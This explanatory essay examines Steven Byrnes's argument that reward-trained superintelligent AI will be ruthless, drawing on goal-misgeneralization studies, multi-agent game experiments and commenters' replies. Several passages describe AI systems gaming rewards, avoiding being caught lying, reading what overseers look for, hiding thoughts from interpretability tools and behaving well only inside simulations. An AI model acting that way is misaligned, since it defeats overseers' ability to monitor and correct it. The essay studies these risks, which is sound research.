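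Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that the mildness of today's chatbots is a poor guide to how later AI will behave. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. Byrnes works mainly on a possible future kind of AI that would learn through reward and planning, as he thinks the brain does. He expects such a system, by default, to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies.

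His argument starts from competence. A system that can found companies or invent new sciences can't be picking actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the good ones. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice:

- The system searches for actions that lead to outcomes it favours. He calls this consequentialism, and it is what reinforcement learning and planning provide.
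- The system copies what skilled people do in similar situations.

A search for the highest score won't reject an action for hurting someone unless the hurt lowers the score. Byrnes thinks such a search also distorts well-meant objectives. A system rewarded when a person is happy may score best by drugging the person, and one that loses reward when people catch it lying learns to avoid getting caught.

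He cites the experience of people who trained such agents before language models became dominant, and a 2020 DeepMind post on "specification gaming". In one of the post's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This is good evidence that reward-trained agents disregard what their designers meant, but weaker evidence that they are indifferent to people, because no people were involved.

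Byrnes holds that language models get nearly all their ability from imitating people, and since most people aren't ruthless, a system that imitates them won't be either. But he thinks imitation can't carry a system far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years. Humanity started with no textbooks and produced writing, mathematics and industry, and he doesn't believe the models would do anything comparable. He concludes that language models will either stay mild and never become superintelligent, or become ruthless when someone gives them the full power of consequentialism.

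The claim that there are only two routes is the weakest step in the argument. When a commenter asked for the argument behind it, Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things. Otherwise, he said that if another route to superintelligence looked plausible, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. How much ability comes from imitation is also disputed. Another commenter pointed out that developers keep increasing the amount of reinforcement learning in language models, which ought to make Byrnes less certain.

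### Could a good character survive further learning?

In the most developed reply to Byrnes's post, a commenter accepted that future systems will pursue goals but denied that they must be ruthless. Developers already use character training, a kind of post-training that rewards the Assistant for showing good values. The commenter thought that combining early character training with further rounds of it and suitable instructions was more than 50 per cent likely to keep an advanced system decent. After all, people learn throughout their lives and usually interpret new experience through the values they already hold.

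Byrnes answered that a system that learns without limit needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, or errors pile up. In his view, that standard amounts to an objective, and as the system keeps learning from it, the niceness it got from human text becomes increasingly diluted.

A crude calculation helps show what they disagree about. Suppose each part of the training influences the system in proportion to its size, and pretraining counts for 10 units. After 90 units of further learning, pretraining has 10 per cent of the influence, and after 990 units it has 1 per cent. The commenter proposes continuing the character training. If it makes up a tenth of all later learning, its influence settles at about 10 per cent.

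But the influence of character training may not be proportional to its share of the total. A tenth might be enough, because it would shape how the system uses everything else it learns. It might also achieve very little, if the system learns to show good character only during character training. Nobody has run such a system long enough to find out.

Another commenter doubted that an AI would benefit from faking, because deceiving people is hard and developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. If a successful deception brings a reward of 1 and exposure brings a penalty of 20, deception is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 1 in 21, about 5 per cent. Byrnes replied that a superintelligent system could easily work out what its overseers were looking for. He also doubts that tools for reading a network's internal activity would solve the problem,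 since using them to correct the system would train it to hide its thoughts. The commenter expected the overseers' tools to improve along with the systems, just as people's ability to detect false friends evolved alongside their ability to fake friendship.

Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they plan and pursue goals but usually aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks that engineers could probably do something similar, but that nobody yet knows how. When the commenter suggested selecting AIs for trustworthiness the way evolution selected people, Byrnes said engineers almost always write the reward function themselves instead of letting a process like evolution choose it.

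DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents are an exception, because a round of selection adjusted their internal rewards. That selection favoured winning, and the agents' habit of following the flag carrier faded. A companionable trait may therefore last only as long as it helps with whatever the selection favours.

Byrnes also said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped pretraining, trained a system by reinforcement learning from a random start, and got one that wasn't psychopathic.

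### How much the games count for

The game agents mostly fit Byrnes's account. None had an aim in training beyond its rewards, except that AlphaStar was also tied to human play. None is known to have held back for another's sake when its training gave it no reason to. The selfish Coins agents and the early versions of Gran Turismo Sophy didn't, and AlphaGo's slack moves didn't reduce its reward once it was winning. AlphaStar's restraint in selecting units, which its developers traced to human games, fits Byrnes's view that mildness comes from imitation, though that restraint had nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

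Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chess rewards defeating an opponent and offers no chance to harm or spare anyone else, so AlphaZero's games can show at most that it is single-minded, not whether it is considerate or ruthless.

Games in which agents can gain by hurting each other are stronger evidence on this question. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built one called Gathering for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that briefly removes the other from the game. Firing earns no reward in itself. The agents learned from reward alone, with no human examples, and mostly left each other in peace when apples were plentiful. When apples were scarce, they learned to fire much more often, because removing a rival left more apples for them. The learning method was the same in both cases, but the supply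 of apples changed whether aggression increased an agent's reward.

Cooperation also followed the payoffs. OpenAI Five's heroes shared rewards and didn't compete for gold. Someone who expects the worst of reward-trained systems can accept these results, since an agent that maximises a shared reward will cooperate as single-mindedly as another agent competes. The games are evidence against the idea that learning from reward in itself makes an agent hostile, but not against the narrower claim that an agent will disregard anyone its reward leaves out.

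The practical question is then whether designers can write a reward that accounts for everyone the system affects. In Coins they needed only one number, the weight on the other player's score. Racing was harder because Sony had to assign blame for crashes, which proved difficult. A system used outside games would affect many more people and could harm them in many more ways. That is a good reason to take Byrnes's worry seriously, even though the evidence from chess doesn't support it.

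One small observation suggests otherwise. OpenAI Five was receiving no reward when, as Sheever put it, her Viper gave his life for her. A habit the policy had learned by playing with copies of itself carried over to a human teammate. Trained agents carry learned tendencies into new situations, and those tendencies can differ from the reward that produced them.

### When the coin moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed such a difference in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right end of the level, and the only reward came from reaching it. The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran to the end of the level and often went straight past the coin.

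The agent could still avoid pits, but it pursued the wrong goal because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned exactly the same reward in every training level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the agent ignored it far less often.

In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for opening locked chests but not for collecting keys. In training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. An observer might call it greedy, although the keys had never directly earned it a reward.

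*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, behaviour that spectators could easily have taken for loyalty.

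Chance can also affect what these systems learn to prefer. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a maze, then made them choose between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change which one an agent preferred. The AlphaZero networks differed in a similar way over the Berlin defence, although both of their choices were good.

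These results weaken the inference that an agent trained to win wants to win. It may have learned to want something else that coincided with winning during training. Such an agent is not necessarily safer, since it can pursue the wrong aim just as competently and with as little regard for anyone in the way. But the results make it less certain that agents that stop learning after training, as all of these did, will generally seek reward ruthlessly.

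Byrnes can reasonably answer that he is worried about systems that never stop learning. A CoinRun agent that kept training after the coin had moved would lose reward each time it ran past the coin, and would probably learn to go to it. Continued learning pulls an agent towards whatever earns reward, so it would tend to remove useful or harmless habits that cost reward, as well as mistakes.

### Which systems resemble AlphaZero?

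David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, set out a plan to go beyond games in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predict that AI will learn mainly from its own interactions with the world, because systems that depend on human data can't go far beyond what people know. Their agents would learn continuously over months or years and, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, use internal simulations to predict the consequences of their actions.

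Silver and Sutton want the rewards to come from measurements in the world. A health assistant might get its reward from a user's heart rate, sleep and exercise, with feedback from the user adjusting how much each one counts. They suggest that people could correct a badly chosen reward step by step, so that a system told to make paperclips would respond to signs of human concern long before it used up the Earth's resources. They also admit that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. Byrnes considers the alignment problem in their essay unsolved. On his view, a system that learns from signs of human concern has a reason to prevent those signs as well as the harm.

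Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose project is the closest current match to AlphaZero. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the planned system in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*: "No pre-training. No imitation." The company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*) and chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June (Stanciuc 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Sutton has a similar aim and has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*).

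In September, Kahn reported that three of Ineffable's six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at the company. They will know better than most how badly AlphaStar performed when trained without human games, and StarCraft II is much simpler than the world Ineffable wants its system to understand. So far the company has announced its method and a great deal of funding but has not shown a trained agent, so nobody can say yet whether the system would work or whether it would be ruthless.

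DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2025, resembles AlphaZero mainly in name. It learned to solve mathematics and programming problems through reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, and its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. "Zero" means that it was given no worked solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from human writing.

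*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to self-play. One model invents programming puzzles and also solves them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward for inventing is 1 minus the success rate, so a puzzle solved one time in four earns 0.75. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle means people supplied no puzzles, but the models were Qwen and Llama networks that had already been through ordinary pretraining.

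Zhao and colleagues report an "uh-oh moment" in which a version of their system based on Llama, while inventing a puzzle, wrote that it aimed to outsmart both intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". AlphaZero couldn't have written that under any reward, because it produces moves and not text. On the persona account, the model picked up the boast from its training on human writing, which is full of boastful machines. That is a more ordinary explanation than self-play breeding contempt for people.

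Both projects are therefore mixed cases, like AlphaStar. So are ordinary chatbots, which get some reinforcement learning after pretraining. Evidence from AlphaZero applies to these systems only to the extent that training on reward has replaced what they learned from people, and researchers disagree about how much it has.

### What a better test would need

A useful experiment would train agents from a random start, with no human examples, in a world that offers several aims and more than one way to achieve each. It would also need bystanders whom the agent can harm or spare and whose welfare isn't part of its reward.

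An agent that delivers parcels in a simulated town might be able to save time by driving through gardens. If it crosses 90 per cent of empty gardens and 88 per cent of occupied ones, the occupants make little difference to its route. If it crosses only 30 per cent of the occupied ones, something about the occupants affects its choice. Researchers would have to make sure that people in gardens had never slowed the agent down, since otherwise it might only be avoiding obstacles. They would also have to check that its network registers the occupants at all. They could then increase the time saved until the agent started crossing occupied gardens, to measure how much reward it would give up to avoid them.

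The comparison groups would matter as much as the agent. Agents that had first shared rewards with partners might also spare the bystanders, as OpenAI Five's habits carried over to human teammates, or they might ignore anyone outside the team. A group that started by copying people would test whether imitation is what makes a system mild. Each group would need many training runs, because results from environments related to CoinRun show how much can depend on the random starting point.

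Existing studies cover parts of this design:

- DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that learned without human examples from millions of tasks in simulated worlds, often alongside other players. The researchers were testing general ability and didn't measure how the agents treated bystanders.
- In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán and colleagues put trained agents among unfamiliar ones in more than 80 social situations, including some where resources are shared. Each situation is a small game with its own reward.
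- Wainwright and Eckersley built *SafeLife* (2019) to measure needless damage. Their agents earned rewards for changing patterns on a grid that also held patterns unrelated to the task. Trained on the task reward alone, the agents did it well and wrecked a good deal else.

*SafeLife* comes nearest to measuring restraint, and its result favours Byrnes, although its bystanders are patterns of coloured cells.

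Silver apparently has an experiment like this in mind. In the WIRED article *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he says that developing the technology inside simulations will let his company see how an agent behaves towards others, including "lesser intelligences". That would be much better evidence than any number of chess games. Byrnes objects that a sufficiently capable system will be able to tell a simulation from the real world, and behave well only in the simulation. A simple agent couldn't do that, so its behaviour in a test would be easier to trust, but that behaviour would be a less reliable guide to the systems Silver hopes to build.
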